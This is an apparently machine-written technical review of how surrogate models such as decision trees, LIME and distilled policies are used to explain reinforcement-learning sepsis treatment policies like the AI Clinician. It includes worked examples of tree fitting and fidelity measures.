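# Post-hoc surrogate explanations of learned clinical treatment policies

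## Learned sepsis treatment policies and why they need explaining

A clinical treatment policy is a rule for choosing a treatment based on a patient's current condition. Clinicians follow such rules, most of which are unwritten. Researchers have also derived policies from hospital records using reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a program searches for the decisions that bring the largest total reward over time. In intensive care, the decisions are often about doses, and the reward usually depends on whether the patient survives. The resulting policy is often in a form that people can't read.

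One way to explain a learned policy is to leave it as it is and train a simpler model, called a surrogate, to predict its decisions. People then read the surrogate instead of the policy. Another way is to vary the policy's inputs and see how its decisions change. Most of this work concerns sepsis, particularly what doses of intravenous fluid and vasopressor drugs a patient should get.

### Sepsis and its treatment

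Sepsis is organ damage caused by the body's own response to an infection. *The Third International Consensus Definitions for Sepsis and Septic Shock (Sepsis-3)* (Singer, Deutschman et al., 2016) gives the current definition, which the studies of learned policies described below use to select patients. Under this definition, an infected patient has sepsis if their Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA) score rises by two or more points. SOFA gives 0 to 4 points to each of six systems (lungs, blood clotting, liver, circulation, brain and kidneys), for a total of 0 to 24. More than 10% of patients who meet the definition die in hospital.

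The score was at first a descriptive tool. Lobo, Roepke and colleagues (2025), in *Using the SOFA 2.0 score*, point out that its designers did not intend it to predict who would die, and describe a 2025 revision with new thresholds. The sepsis policies discussed here use the original version, in which the points for circulation depend partly on drugs. A patient on a low dose of norepinephrine gets 3 points and a patient on a higher dose gets 4, so the score measures treatment as well as illness, which matters for anyone trying to interpret a policy.

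Mean arterial pressure and lactate also come up constantly. Mean arterial pressure is the average pressure in the arteries over a heartbeat, and it falls in severe sepsis because the blood vessels widen. Lactate is a product of metabolism that builds up in the blood when tissues run short of oxygen. Clinicians read a high lactate as a warning, but the review *Hyper-inflammation and immunosuppression* notes that it can also rise when blood pressure, heart rate and urine output are all normal. In septic shock, the most dangerous form of sepsis, the patient needs vasopressors to keep mean arterial pressure at 65 mm Hg or above and has a lactate over 2 mmol/L despite adequate fluid. More than 40% of these patients die in hospital.

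Intravenous fluid adds volume to the circulation, which returns more blood to the heart and lets it pump more. This works in only about half of patients with septic shock, according to *Optimizing Timing and Dose of Starting Norepinephrine and Vasopressin in Septic Shock*, and too much fluid can do harm. Vasopressors narrow the blood vessels. Norepinephrine, the usual first choice, raises the resistance of the arteries. It also pushes blood that has pooled in the veins back towards the heart, according to *Hour-1 Sepsis Bundle*. Too much norepinephrine can disturb the heart's rhythm or deprive tissues of blood.

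Clinicians have long disagreed about how to balance fluids and vasopressors. The Society of Critical Care Medicine's *Surviving Sepsis Campaign Adult Guidelines* (2026) suggest giving patients with septic shock or poor blood flow to the tissues at least 30 mL of fluid per kilogram in the first three hours, which is about two litres for a 70 kg person. If blood pressure stays low, the next step is vasopressors, with an initial target of 65 mm Hg, or 60 to 65 for patients aged 65 and over. If blood flow is still poor after that, the guidelines accept either a liberal or a restrictive approach to further fluid, though the panel rates the evidence as low in certainty.

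Trials have not settled whether an individual patient should get more fluid or earlier vasopressors. In *Early Vasopressor Initiation Before Complete Fluid Resuscitation in Adults With Septic Shock*, a 2026 systematic review of 11 studies and 18,362 adults, starting vasopressors early reduced fluid volume and raised blood pressure sooner but did not improve survival. The two large randomised trials in the review, CLOVERS and ARISE FLUIDS, found no overall advantage. These results are averages, so some patients may still do better on more fluid and others on earlier vasopressors, and the people who build learned policies hope to tell these patients apart.

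### The AI Clinician

Matthieu Komorowski and colleagues at Imperial College London and several American institutions published a system called the AI Clinician in 2018. Its design is simple enough to introduce most of the vocabulary.

Its developers took 17,083 admissions of adults with sepsis from MIMIC-III, an open database of intensive care admissions at a Boston teaching hospital between 2001 and 2012. For each admission they extracted 48 variables, including age, earlier illnesses, vital signs, laboratory results, and the fluids and vasopressors the patient had received. They divided each record into four-hour windows covering up to 72 hours around the estimated onset of sepsis. Within each window they averaged or summed the measurements, so heart rate became a four-hour mean and urine output a four-hour total.

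They then modeled the course of the illness as a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of states, actions, transition probabilities and rewards. In an MDP, the next state depends only on the current state and action.

- **States.** Each window is a point in a space of 48 dimensions. A clustering algorithm sorted the points into 750 groups of similar windows, and each group became one state. Two more states stand for death and discharge.
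- **Actions.** The developers divided each treatment into five levels: none, and four bands that each hold a quarter of the non-zero doses. Five fluid levels times five vasopressor levels make 25 possible actions. The top fluid band starts at 530 mL per window.
- **Transitions.** They counted how often patients in one state, after a given action, turned up in each other state in the next window, and turned the counts into probabilities. They left out transitions that occurred fewer than five times and limited the choice to actions that clinicians had taken fairly often.
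- **Rewards.** A patient who was alive after 90 days brought a reward of +100 at the end of the record, and a patient who died brought −100. Nothing in between counted.

A discount factor of 0.99 per window makes later rewards worth slightly less than earlier ones. Survival 18 windows (72 hours) away counts for about 83 points instead of 100.

The central quantity is the Q-value, the policy's estimate of the future reward that follows from giving a certain treatment in a certain state. Write s for the state, a for the action and s′ for the next state. T is the transition probability, R the reward, γ the discount factor, and V(s′) the value of the next state if treatment continues according to the policy. Then

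Q(s, a) = Σ T(s′, s, a) × [R(s′) + γV(s′)],

where the sum runs over all the possible next states. Take an invented case in which one dose leads straight to survival for 80% of patients and to death for 20%. Its Q-value is 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 100 = 60. If another dose splits the same patients 70 to 30, its Q-value is 40, and the policy picks the first. In the real model most next states are other clusters, so their values have to be known first. Policy iteration deals with this by starting from a random policy, working out the value of every state under it, switching each state to its best action, and repeating until nothing changes. What comes out is a table with 750 rows and one pair of doses in each.

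All of this is offline learning, in which the program works from a fixed set of old records and cannot try a treatment to see what happens. Raghu, Komorowski and colleagues (2017), in *Continuous State-Space Models for Optimal Sepsis Treatment*, warn that this makes a truly optimal policy hard to learn, since the records cover only what physicians chose to do. The same restriction applies to testing. Nobody had treated patients by the AI Clinician's policy, so its developers had to use off-policy evaluation, which meant estimating the policy's performance from records of patients whom clinicians had treated in their own way.

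The developers used weighted importance sampling. For each window in a patient's record, they divided the probability that the new policy would give the recorded treatment by the probability that clinicians would. They multiplied these ratios along the record and used the product as the patient's weight in an average of outcomes. If a policy always picks the same action in a given state, any patient whose clinicians departed from it even once gets a weight of zero. To avoid this, they softened the policy for the test so that it picked its preferred action 99% of the time and one of the other 24 actions the remaining 1%. A single departure still greatly reduces a patient's weight, so the estimate depends mostly on patients whose treatment resembled the policy's throughout.

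The developers built 500 versions of the model from different random draws of the data, kept the one with the best lower confidence bound, and tested it on 79,073 admissions to 128 other intensive care units in the United States. By their estimate, the policy had a median value of 84.5 there, against 56.9 for the clinicians' policy. These values are points on a reward scale from −100 to +100, not survival rates. The developers acknowledged that the estimator can be biased and said the system needed prospective trials.

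The policy also called for less fluid on average than patients received, and for vasopressors 30% of the time, whereas patients received them 17% of the time. The vasopressor dose that patients received was very close to the policy's dose 58% of the time, but most of this agreement must be on giving none. If clinicians withheld vasopressors in 83% of windows and the policy in 70%, both withheld them in at least 53%, which leaves at most about five percentage points for matching nonzero doses.

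### From a table to a network

Work on replacing the clusters had started before 2018. Komorowski and colleagues had described an earlier clustered model in 2016, and Raghu and colleagues used a similar one, with 1,250 clusters, as their baseline. Clustering assigns the same treatment to every patient in a group, whatever their differences. To keep those differences, Raghu and colleagues fed each patient's measurements directly into a neural network.

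*Deep Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (Raghu, Komorowski and colleagues, 2017), their second paper of that year, uses data from 17,898 patients in MIMIC-III and the same kind of 25-action grid. It trains a deep Q-network that takes the state as a list of 48 numbers, passes it through two hidden layers of 128 units each, and returns 25 Q-values, one for each pair of doses. The policy is to give the pair with the highest Q-value.

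The network trains on recorded steps, each consisting of a state, the action the clinicians took, the reward and the next state. For each step, the program computes a target, the reward plus the discounted Q-value of the best action in the next state, and adjusts the network's weights to bring its Q-value for the recorded action closer to that target. The targets would shift constantly if they came from the network being trained, so a separate copy, updated only at intervals, supplies them to keep training steady. The network also splits each Q-value into two parts, one for the patient's condition regardless of the dose and one for what the chosen dose adds.

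The reward is more elaborate than the AI Clinician's. Survival brings +15 and death −15, but the policy is also rewarded or penalized in every window. Each one-point rise in the SOFA score lowers the reward by 0.125, each one-point fall raises it by the same amount, and a change in lactate can move it by up to 2 in either direction. A SOFA score that stays the same above zero brings a small penalty. The rewards in each window were meant to give the program an earlier sign of whether a treatment was working.

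A patient whose mean arterial pressure is below 70 mm Hg and who is on no vasopressor scores 1 SOFA point for circulation. Starting a low dose of norepinephrine raises that to 3. If the study computed SOFA by the published table, starting the drug lowers the policy's reward by 0.25 before it has done anything for the patient. That penalty is small next to 15 and may not change a single dose, but nobody could tell from the network's weights whether it does.

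In the first paper, Raghu and colleagues estimated hospital mortality at 13.9% under the physicians' policy, 12.8% under a plain network and 11.2% under a network that first compressed the patient's data. In the second, they cautioned that their value estimates might be unreliable. Their policy always chose a single action, so where it differed from the clinicians' choice, the evaluation relied on a model's prediction. They also advised against relying on the policy for patients with SOFA scores above 15, for whom there were few data.

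The two lines of work produced different recommendations on vasopressors. The AI Clinician recommended them far more often than clinicians gave them, while the better-scoring network in the first 2017 paper recommended them sparingly, much as physicians had used them. Both sets of policies were learned from MIMIC-III, and Komorowski and Leo Celi worked on both. The comparison is only rough, because the rewards differed and the AI Clinician's figure comes from the other hospitals. Even so, a clinician who heard both recommendations would have good reason to ask what each was based on.

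The AI Clinician's policy is at least a table, so anyone with the model can print all 750 rows and see which doses go with which state. The states themselves are harder to interpret. Each is a cluster, a region around an average of 48 variables, and has no name like "elderly patient with pneumonia and failing kidneys". The developers showed that the clusters captured diagnoses and medical history to some extent, but this doesn't give clinicians a description they could check. Small changes in several variables at once can also move a patient from one cluster to another, and the recommended dose may then change with no obvious cause at the bedside.

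The network doesn't even have a table to inspect. A reader can enter one patient's 48 numbers and get the dose, but there are too many possible patients to check them all. Even if every variable were reduced to "high" or "low", there would be 2 to the power 48 combinations, about 281 trillion. The network's formula is available but doesn't help, because the connections into the two hidden layers alone have more than 22,000 weights.

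Raghu and colleagues call their policies "clinically interpretable", by which they mostly mean that the overall pattern of doses makes sense to a doctor. The policy rarely gives vasopressors, for instance, which fits the fact that many patients with sepsis do not have low blood pressure. This is a useful check on whether the policy's output is plausible, but a policy can produce a plausible spread of doses while giving particular patients the wrong ones, or the right ones for strange reasons.

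### Kinds of explanation and who wants them

Explanations of such policies differ in timing and scope. Saulières (2026), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, reviews more than 250 papers and sets out the usual terms. A policy is intrinsically interpretable when its own form is readable, as with a short list of rules or a small decision tree. A post-hoc explanation comes after training and leaves the policy unchanged. A surrogate is a post-hoc explanation in the form of a second model that imitates an opaque policy. Someone reading a surrogate tree therefore has to ask how well it imitates the policy, whereas a tree that is itself the policy shows directly what will determine the dose.

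Both approaches are common. Among the works on readable policies that Saulières lists, 54 learn a single readable policy from the start, though in some of them the goal was better performance rather than explanation, and 34 fit a surrogate. Half of the surrogates are decision trees. The AI Clinician's developers also used a post-hoc method, a random forest (a model that combines many decision trees), to estimate which variables mattered most.

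A global explanation covers the whole policy, for instance by listing the variables that most affect its doses across all patients, while a local explanation covers a single decision. The two can differ, since lactate might strongly affect the policy's doses in general but play no part in the dose it suggests for a particular patient.

Developers want explanations so that they can find faults in a policy, and medical records can introduce many. The AI Clinician's developers excluded patients whose vasopressors had been stopped shortly before death, because doctors were no longer trying to prolong these patients' lives. Including them would have led to spurious recommendations. The database also files each laboratory result under the time of sampling, so the program saw some results before any clinician could have. Shifting the slower tests by four hours made no significant difference to the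 policy's estimated value. The developers anticipated both problems, but an explanation is most useful for those they did not anticipate, such as a policy that relies on a variable that only records what the doctors had already decided.

The clinician's interest is narrower and more urgent. Suppose the system suggests starting norepinephrine for a woman whose mean arterial pressure is 68 mm Hg, slightly above the guideline target. Her doctor has to accept or refuse the suggestion, probably within minutes. A ranking of variables across thousands of other patients will not help much with that decision. If the doctor knows that the suggestion depends on a rising lactate, the doctor can consider whether the lactate has some other cause. It would also help to know what information the policy lacked, such as an examination finding that nobody entered in the record.

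A regulator or hospital committee has to decide, without a particular patient in mind, whether the system should be used at all and for whom. It therefore needs to know which inputs the policy depends on, which patients' records it learned from, and the conditions in which it has little data, such as very high SOFA scores. Regulators and committees also have the most reason to ask for proof that the explanation matches the policy, since they may approve the system based on the explanation and never see the policy make a decision.

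## How a surrogate of a treatment policy is built

To build a surrogate, a researcher chooses a set of patient states, feeds each one to the policy and records the treatment it outputs. The researcher then trains a simple model to predict those treatments from the patients' measurements, and interprets this simpler model as an explanation of the policy. For a sepsis policy, the states are usually four-hour windows from the same hospital database used to train the policy.

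The surrogate is trained to predict the policy's output, regardless of the treatment the patient actually received. If the clinicians withheld norepinephrine in some time window and the policy outputs a low dose, the surrogate has to predict the low dose. A model trained on the clinicians' doses would describe the clinicians' decisions instead of the policy's.

The surrogate's inputs can differ from the policy's. *Distributional Off-Policy Evaluation with Deep Quantile Process Regression* (2026) uses a grid of 25 sepsis treatments like the AI Clinician's, but a separate network converts each patient's 44 recorded features into a learned summary of the patient's condition. Rules about that summary would refer to numbers with no clinical name, so a readable surrogate of a policy that takes the summary as input would have to use the 44 features instead.

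### Fitting a tree

Take an invented policy that decides only whether to give a vasopressor, and suppose a researcher has its decisions for ten windows.

| Mean arterial pressure (mm Hg) | Lactate (mmol/L) | Policy gives a vasopressor |
|---|---|---|
| 57 | 2.4 | yes |
| 60 | 1.6 | yes |
| 63 | 2.8 | yes |
| 70 | 5.0 | yes |
| 66 | 1.9 | no |
| 68 | 2.7 | no |
| 69 | 1.1 | no |
| 74 | 3.1 | no |
| 79 | 1.5 | no |
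| 85 | 2.3 | no |

A classification tree is a sequence of yes-or-no tests that ends in a prediction. A tree with the single test "pressure below 65" predicts a vasopressor in three windows and none in the other seven. It matches the policy in nine of the ten windows and misses the fourth patient, whose pressure is 70 and lactate is 5. Someone who read this tree would conclude that the policy treats low blood pressure, and would not learn that lactate can also matter. If a second test, "lactate above 4", is applied to the windows with a pressure of 65 or more, the tree matches the policy in all ten.

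In general terms, write π(s) for the policy's treatment in state s and h(s) for the surrogate's prediction. The researcher looks for the h that minimizes

(1/n) × Σ 1[h(sᵢ) ≠ π(sᵢ)], with size(h) ≤ K,

where the sum runs over the n chosen states and the bracket counts 1 when the two treatments differ and 0 when they agree. The result is the share of states in which surrogate and policy differ, 0.1 for the one-test tree and 0 for the two-test tree. Size can mean the depth of the tree or its number of leaves, which are the end points where it makes a prediction. Without the limit K, a tree could go on splitting until almost every window had a leaf to itself. It would then match the policy perfectly on those windows and be as hard to read as the original.

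Comparing every possible tree takes too long when there are 48 variables and thousands of windows, so the standard algorithm, CART, builds the tree one split at a time. It tries every cut on every variable and keeps the split that leaves the two groups least mixed. The usual measure of mixture is the Gini impurity, 1 − Σ pₐ², where pₐ is the share of windows in the group for which the policy's treatment is a. The ten windows contain four with a vasopressor and six without, so their impurity is 1 − 0.4² − 0.6² = 0.48. Cutting at a pressure of 65 produces a group of three with an impurity of 0 and a group of seven with an impurity of about 0.245. Their average, weighted by group size, is 0.17. The best cut on lactate lowers it only to 0.40, so CART splits on pressure first. It then repeats the search within each group until it reaches the size limit or finds no useful split.

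The algorithm chooses splits by impurity, even though the researcher wants to reduce mismatches, because a useful split can leave the number of mismatches unchanged. For example, policies for sepsis often withhold vasopressors, and a split might separate patients who go without them 60% of the time from patients who go without them 95% of the time. The best single prediction in both groups is "none", so the number of mismatches stays the same. But the impurity falls, so the algorithm can make this split and refine the groups with later ones.

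CART never goes back to revise a split, so the tree it produces may not be the best of its size. The exact cuts are also partly arbitrary. Any cut between 63 and 66 sorts the ten windows in the same way, so the 65 in the tree is not evidence that the policy has a threshold at 65, even though 65 is the guideline target.

### What the surrogate predicts

The policy's chosen treatment is the simplest thing to predict. In a policy built on Q-values this is π(s) = argmaxₐ Q(s, a), and the other 24 Q-values go unused. The researcher can instead turn the Q-values into probabilities with the softmax formula,

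p(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a)/τ) / Σ_b exp(Q(s, b)/τ),

where the sum runs over all the treatments b and τ is a setting called the temperature. Or the surrogate can predict the 25 Q-values themselves.

Suppose three doses have Q-values of 9.0, 8.8 and 5.0. If the target is the chosen dose, predicting the second dose counts as the same error as predicting the third, although the second has almost as high a Q-value as the first and the third has a much lower one. Softmax probabilities with a temperature of 1 are 54%, 45% and 1%, which preserves the near-tie. At a temperature of 0.1, they are 88%, 12% and practically zero. At 0.01, the first dose gets practically all the probability, so the target is again just the chosen dose. The effect of a given temperature depends on the scale of the rewards, so a value that suits a policy with rewards of up to 15 would give much sharper probabilities for the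 AI Clinician, whose rewards go up to 100.

Rusu, Gómez Colmenarejo and colleagues (2015), in *Policy Distillation*, compared all of these targets. They trained new neural networks to imitate networks that played Atari games, and each target came with its own measure of error:

- **Chosen action:** the negative logarithm of the probability that the new network gives to the original's choice.
- **Probabilities:** the Kullback-Leibler divergence, Σₐ p(a | s) × ln[p(a | s)/q(a | s)], where q is the new network's probability. It is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical.
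- **Q-values:** the squared difference between the original and predicted Q-values, added up over the actions.

On the game Breakout, the network trained to predict Q-values scored 34% as much as the original, the one trained on chosen actions 78%, and the one trained on probabilities 95%. Training on Q-values did worst and training on probabilities did best on all four games compared. Rusu and colleagues point out that the best action often beats the next by a very small margin, which contributes almost nothing to a squared error. The new network can therefore predict every Q-value quite accurately and still pick the wrong action. They found that a temperature of 0.01 worked best. *Practical Policy Distillation for Reinforcement Learning in Radio Access Networks* (2025) uses the same divergence, again with a temperature, to shrink controllers for mobile networks.

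There is reason to expect similar trouble with Q-values in sepsis, which probably vary mostly with how ill the patient is, whatever the dose. A tree fitted to Q-values chooses splits that reduce their variance, so it may use its few splits on variables that predict death and have none left for those that determine the choice of dose. A surrogate fitted to Q-values would also be awkward to read. *Toward Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning with Linear Model U-Trees* (Liu, Schulte and colleagues, 2018) fitted a separate tree for each action, with a linear formula in every leaf, to networks that played simple games. The formulas allow smaller trees, but the sepsis grid would require 25 of them, and a reader would have to work out each tree's prediction to find the recommended dose.

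The Atari results are only a rough guide here, since the imitators were neural networks that didn't have to be readable. In *From Black Box to Bedside*, Lan, Yu and Charles tried all three targets when they distilled a sepsis policy into shallow trees.

### What kind of model to fit

Besides trees, Saulières lists graphs, short programs, sets of rules and equations as forms a surrogate can take. The form determines what a reader can learn from the surrogate.

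A single small tree can be read as rules. The tree in the invented example can be written as "give a vasopressor if the pressure is below 65, or if it is higher but the lactate is above 4". It also explains individual decisions, because each patient follows one path from the first test to a leaf. For the fourth patient the path is "pressure not below 65, lactate above 4". Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*, had a language model turn such paths into sentences for agents in simulated search-and-rescue tasks and games. Another language model usually ranked these explanations above ones written from examples of the agent's behavior or without any such information. The sentences describe the tree, so if it differs from the policy in a given state, they can be wrong about the policy, and fluent wording will make the error harder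 to notice. Zhang and colleagues also caution that a decision tree does not model causes.

A random forest usually matches a policy better than one small tree does. It consists of perhaps several hundred trees, each trained on a random draw of the windows and limited to a random selection of variables at each split. The forest predicts whatever most of its trees predict. That is too many trees to read, so researchers summarize them with importance scores. One common score adds up how much the splits on each variable reduce the impurity. In the two-test tree above, the pressure split lowers the impurity from 0.48 to 0.17 and the lactate split removes the rest, which gives pressure 64% of the total and lactate 36%. A forest averages these shares over its trees. The scores rank the variables, but they don't show that low pressure and high lactate each lead to a vasopressor, or that lactate matters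 only when the pressure is adequate.

Both of these models describe the whole policy. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which describes only the neighborhood of one case. The program makes many altered versions of the case, obtains the original model's output for each, and fits a linear model in which close versions count for more than distant ones. Write x for the case, z for an altered version, f for the original model's output and g for the linear model. LIME minimizes

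Σ w(z) × (f(z) − g(z))², with w(z) = exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²),

where D is a measure of distance and σ sets the width of the neighborhood. A limit on the number of variables in g keeps the explanation short. Ribeiro and colleagues illustrate this with a model that predicts flu. The explanation lists sneezing and headache as reasons for the prediction and the absence of fatigue as a reason against it, and a doctor can compare the list with what they know of the disease.

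For a treatment policy, f could be 1 when the policy returns the dose in question and 0 when it doesn't. Suppose the invented policy really follows the two-test rule, and we apply LIME to the fourth patient. If the lactate is lowered below 4, the policy no longer gives the vasopressor, but moving the pressure a few points up or down changes nothing. The linear model will therefore put nearly all its weight on lactate. This is the right explanation for this patient, and the one-test tree would not have provided it, despite agreeing with the policy 90% of the time.

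The answer depends on choices that have no obvious medical basis. If σ is large, the fit includes versions with a pressure below 65, and the weight on pressure in the surrogate increases. The distance depends on how many mm Hg of pressure count as much as one mmol/L of lactate. The published version creates altered cases by switching features off, such as by removing words from a text, but it isn't clear what switching off a blood pressure would mean. Changing the measurements independently can produce impossible patients, such as one whose mean arterial pressure is above the systolic pressure.

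A straight line also fits poorly to an output that jumps from 0 to 1, and it can predict values outside that range. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes two alternatives, fitting the logarithm of the odds or bending the line into an S-shaped curve. Both make the weights harder to interpret, because they no longer correspond to changes in the probability. The log-odds are also infinite when the policy's output is exactly 0 or 1. Ribeiro and colleagues note that there may be no accurate linear explanation if the model behaves irregularly even close to the case, and they suggest showing users how well the line fits.

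In *Interpretable Local Tree Surrogate Policies*, Mern, Krishnan and colleagues (2022) object that small changes in the sampled cases can drastically change LIME's linear models. They also think it wasteful to explain what a policy would do in arbitrary variations of the current state, most of which will never arise. Their own surrogate is a tree of future actions, which resembles a treatment plan more than a set of diagnostic tests. They intended it for people who must approve a recommendation before anyone acts on it.

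The program starts many simulated copies of the present patient, gives them all the policy's recommended treatment and moves each forward by one step. Since the outcome is partly random, the copies end up in different states. The program then groups them by the action the policy would choose next, and repeats the process for each group. For example, the policy might keep the dose in 60 of 100 copies, raise it in 30 and stop it in 10. If only two branches are allowed, the program keeps the two most common actions and assigns the other 10 copies to whichever branch loses less according to the policy's Q-values. It adds branches until the total loss is small enough or the tree reaches its maximum width. Each branch shows the probability of reaching it and the policy's estimate of its value. A doctor could learn from such a tree that starting norepinephrine now will probably mean continuing it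 for the next eight hours. The tree is less useful for showing which measurements led to the recommendation, although it can show the average state of the patients in each branch. The method also requires a simulator that can produce the patient's next state.

### Running the surrogate to collect new states

In games and robotics, researchers often want the surrogate to replace the original policy, which makes the choice of training states a serious problem. A surrogate trained on states that the original policy reached may make a small mistake and end up in a state unlike any in its training data, where it is more likely to make another. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) shows that a surrogate that errs in a fraction ε of the original policy's states can make as many as T²ε mistakes when it chooses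 the actions itself for T steps. For 18 four-hour windows and an error rate of 2%, that is about 6.5 mistakes per patient in the worst case, compared with 0.36 if the errors did not compound.

Their remedy is the DAgger (dataset aggregation) algorithm. It first runs the original policy, records the states and actions, and trains an imitator on them. It then runs the imitator, collects the states it reaches, and looks up what the original policy would have done in each. It adds these pairs to the earlier ones, trains a new imitator on the enlarged set, and repeats the cycle. The researcher keeps the imitator that does best in validation. The worst case then grows in proportion to T instead of T², provided that the original policy can recover quickly from an imitator's mistake, which is not a safe assumption in sepsis.

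DAgger treats all mistakes alike. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, extended it in an algorithm called VIPER, which trains decision trees and concentrates on the states where a wrong action costs most. The weight of a state is

w(s) = V(s) − minₐ Q(s, a),

the difference between following the policy and taking the worst available action. If the Q-values in one state range from 11.8 to 12.0, its weight is 0.2. If they range from −4 to 9 in another, its weight is 13. Before training each tree, VIPER draws a new sample from the collected states in proportion to these weights, so the second state turns up 65 times as often as the first. CART then works as usual, and its limited number of splits go mostly to states where the choice matters.

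Bastani and colleagues constructed a small problem to show why this helps. One policy differs from the best policy in a single state and earns nothing, while another differs almost everywhere and earns nearly the full reward. Counting mismatches would rank the first policy higher. On the game Pong, VIPER needed a tree of 769 nodes to play perfectly, and DAgger needed 7,967. A tree of 3 nodes was enough to balance a pole on a moving cart.

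A tree of 769 nodes is too large for a person to read, but Bastani and colleagues wanted trees mainly because a computer can check their properties. When they checked a 31-node tree for a simplified version of Pong, they found that it could miss the ball if the ball started near the edge of the screen, a mistake the original network did not make. A surrogate may therefore have a fault that the original policy lacks, so developers have to test whether the policy has the same fault before they try to repair anything.

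VIPER does not guarantee a good tree. *Iterative Bounding MDPs* (2021) notes that the tree performs poorly when no tree can approximate the original policy well, and *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) reports that VIPER's trees do not achieve the best available trade-off between size and performance.

### Why hospital records do not allow this

DAgger and VIPER depend on running the surrogate to see which states it reaches. Ross and colleagues note that when a system's dynamics are unknown, the only way to sample the states a policy reaches is to execute it. In sepsis, that would mean treating patients according to a rough copy of an untested policy. The researcher can still find out what the policy would do in any state, but cannot generate the states that would follow. The records contain only states that arose under clinicians' treatment.

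A surrogate used only for explanation never treats anyone, so its mistakes cannot accumulate as they do in Pong. But the policy it explains would still lead patients into different states from those in the records. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that this must happen whenever an offline policy improves on the one that produced its data. The AI Clinician's policy, for example, gives vasopressors more often than clinicians did and uses less fluid. If hospitals adopted it, more patients would be on a vasopressor after relatively little fluid. Such patients are less common in the records, so the surrogate has fewer windows from which to learn what the policy does with them next, and they count for little in the overall match.

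VIPER's weights, at least, do not require new states, so a researcher could calculate w(s) for every recorded window and train the tree on a weighted sample. But the formula uses the Q-value of the worst treatment, which clinicians may hardly ever have given in that situation. The network would then have little or no data on what happens after that treatment, and the weights would depend on some of its least reliable estimates.

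A surrogate can be built using simulated patients. In *Learning sparse symbolic policies for sepsis treatment*, Pettit, Petersen and colleagues (2021) used a computer model of the immune response to infection, in which a policy adjusts 11 signaling molecules every 12 simulated hours using hypothetical drugs rather than fluids and vasopressors. They trained a neural network in the simulator and then simplified its policy, testing each version on 100 simulated patients. They first fixed some of the drugs at the highest or lowest dose, accepting a change if performance fell by less than 5%. They then searched for formulas to replace the network's remaining outputs, and finally set as many drugs as they could to zero. The final policy uses short formulas to dose two drugs, gives three at constant doses and leaves six unused.

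Simulated mortality was 55.7% without treatment and 10.3% under the network. It rose to 37.0% when Pettit and colleagues fixed some of the doses, then fell to 33.0% with formulas and 29.0% in the final version. They present the higher mortality as a trade-off for simplicity, and they could measure it only because they had a simulator. The formulas also describe the network poorly, since a policy with nearly three times the mortality must treat many patients differently.

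An MDP estimated from hospital records can also serve as a simulator. *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC* (2026) models sepsis this way and uses the model's transition probabilities to compute which states a trained policy reaches, without new patients. A researcher could run DAgger or VIPER, or build a tree of future actions, inside such a model. However, the transition probabilities for treatments that clinicians seldom gave are estimated from few patients, so the simulated states are least trustworthy where the policy differs most from what clinicians did.

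## Measuring whether the surrogate matches the policy

The usual measure of a surrogate is its fidelity, the share of states in which it chooses the same treatment as the policy. With π(s) for the policy's treatment and h(s) for the surrogate's, as before,

fidelity = (1/n) × Σ 1[h(sᵢ) = π(sᵢ)],

where the bracket now counts agreements instead of mismatches. Researchers need to calculate it on data that they kept out of the surrogate's training, since a large tree can memorize individual windows. With hospital records that means keeping out whole patients. Consecutive windows from one patient are often nearly identical, so testing on the second proves little if the tree was trained on the first.

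Fidelity is separate from clinician agreement, which is the share of recorded decisions in which the policy chooses what the clinician chose. If a surrogate matched a policy in 99% of windows but the policy matched the clinicians in 40%, the surrogate would accurately describe a policy that doctors would often overrule.

### Common treatments

The AI Clinician's policy gives vasopressors 30% of the time. A surrogate that predicts only whether the policy gives one would therefore have a fidelity of 70% if it always predicted "no", without using any information about the patient. A surrogate with a fidelity of 75% would be barely better, so a fidelity score needs to be compared with the score of the best constant prediction.

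In the ten-window example, the tree with the single test "pressure below 65" has a fidelity of 0.9. The policy withholds the vasopressor in six windows, so the baseline is 0.6. Cohen's kappa is a standard way to correct for agreement that would arise by chance:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ)/(1 − pₑ),

where pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement to expect if the surrogate handed out its predictions at random, in the same proportions. The tree predicts a vasopressor in three windows and the policy gives one in four. By chance, both would choose a vasopressor in 0.3 × 0.4 = 12% of windows and both would choose none in 0.7 × 0.6 = 42%, so pₑ is 0.54. Kappa is then (0.9 − 0.54)/(1 − 0.54), or about 0.78. A perfect match has a kappa of 1, and the surrogate that always predicts "none" has a kappa of 0.

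Kappa doesn't show which decisions the tree gets wrong. To find out, a researcher can calculate the recall for each treatment, which is the share of the policy's uses of that treatment that the surrogate predicts. The one-test tree has a recall of six out of six for "none" and three out of four for vasopressors. It misses the fourth patient's window, where the policy responds to the lactate.

With the full grid of 25 dose pairs, there are up to 25 recalls, one for each pair, and some can be zero with almost no effect on fidelity. If the policy gives the highest dose of both drugs in 1% of windows, never predicting this pair lowers a surrogate's fidelity by one percentage point. Doctors would probably want those decisions explained more than most others.

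A baseline can greatly change how we interpret a fidelity score, as a study of power grids shows. Dmitruka and Freivalds (2026), in *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control*, trained a neural network to prevent overloads in a simulated grid by switching connections, and distilled it into a tree with 100 leaves. The tree chose the network's preferred action, out of 219 possible actions, in 78.3% of test states. However, one leaf covers 89.6% of the samples and always predicts the same action. If the test states resemble these samples, the other leaves can account for at most 10.4 percentage points of the agreement, so a surrogate that always predicted this one action would have a fidelity of at least 67.9%.

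Dmitruka and Freivalds also report that the tree's choice was among the network's three highest-ranked actions 99.9% of the time. By the same arithmetic, the constant prediction would be among them at least 89% of the time.

### Which states count

The AI Clinician's policy is a table with 750 rows, so a researcher could measure a surrogate's fidelity by counting each row once or by weighting each row by the number of patient windows that fall into it. A surrogate that matches the policy on 700 rows has 93% fidelity if each row counts once. Weighted by windows, its fidelity is only 70% if the other 50 rows describe common, mild conditions and contain 30% of all windows, but 99% if they describe rare emergencies and contain 1%.

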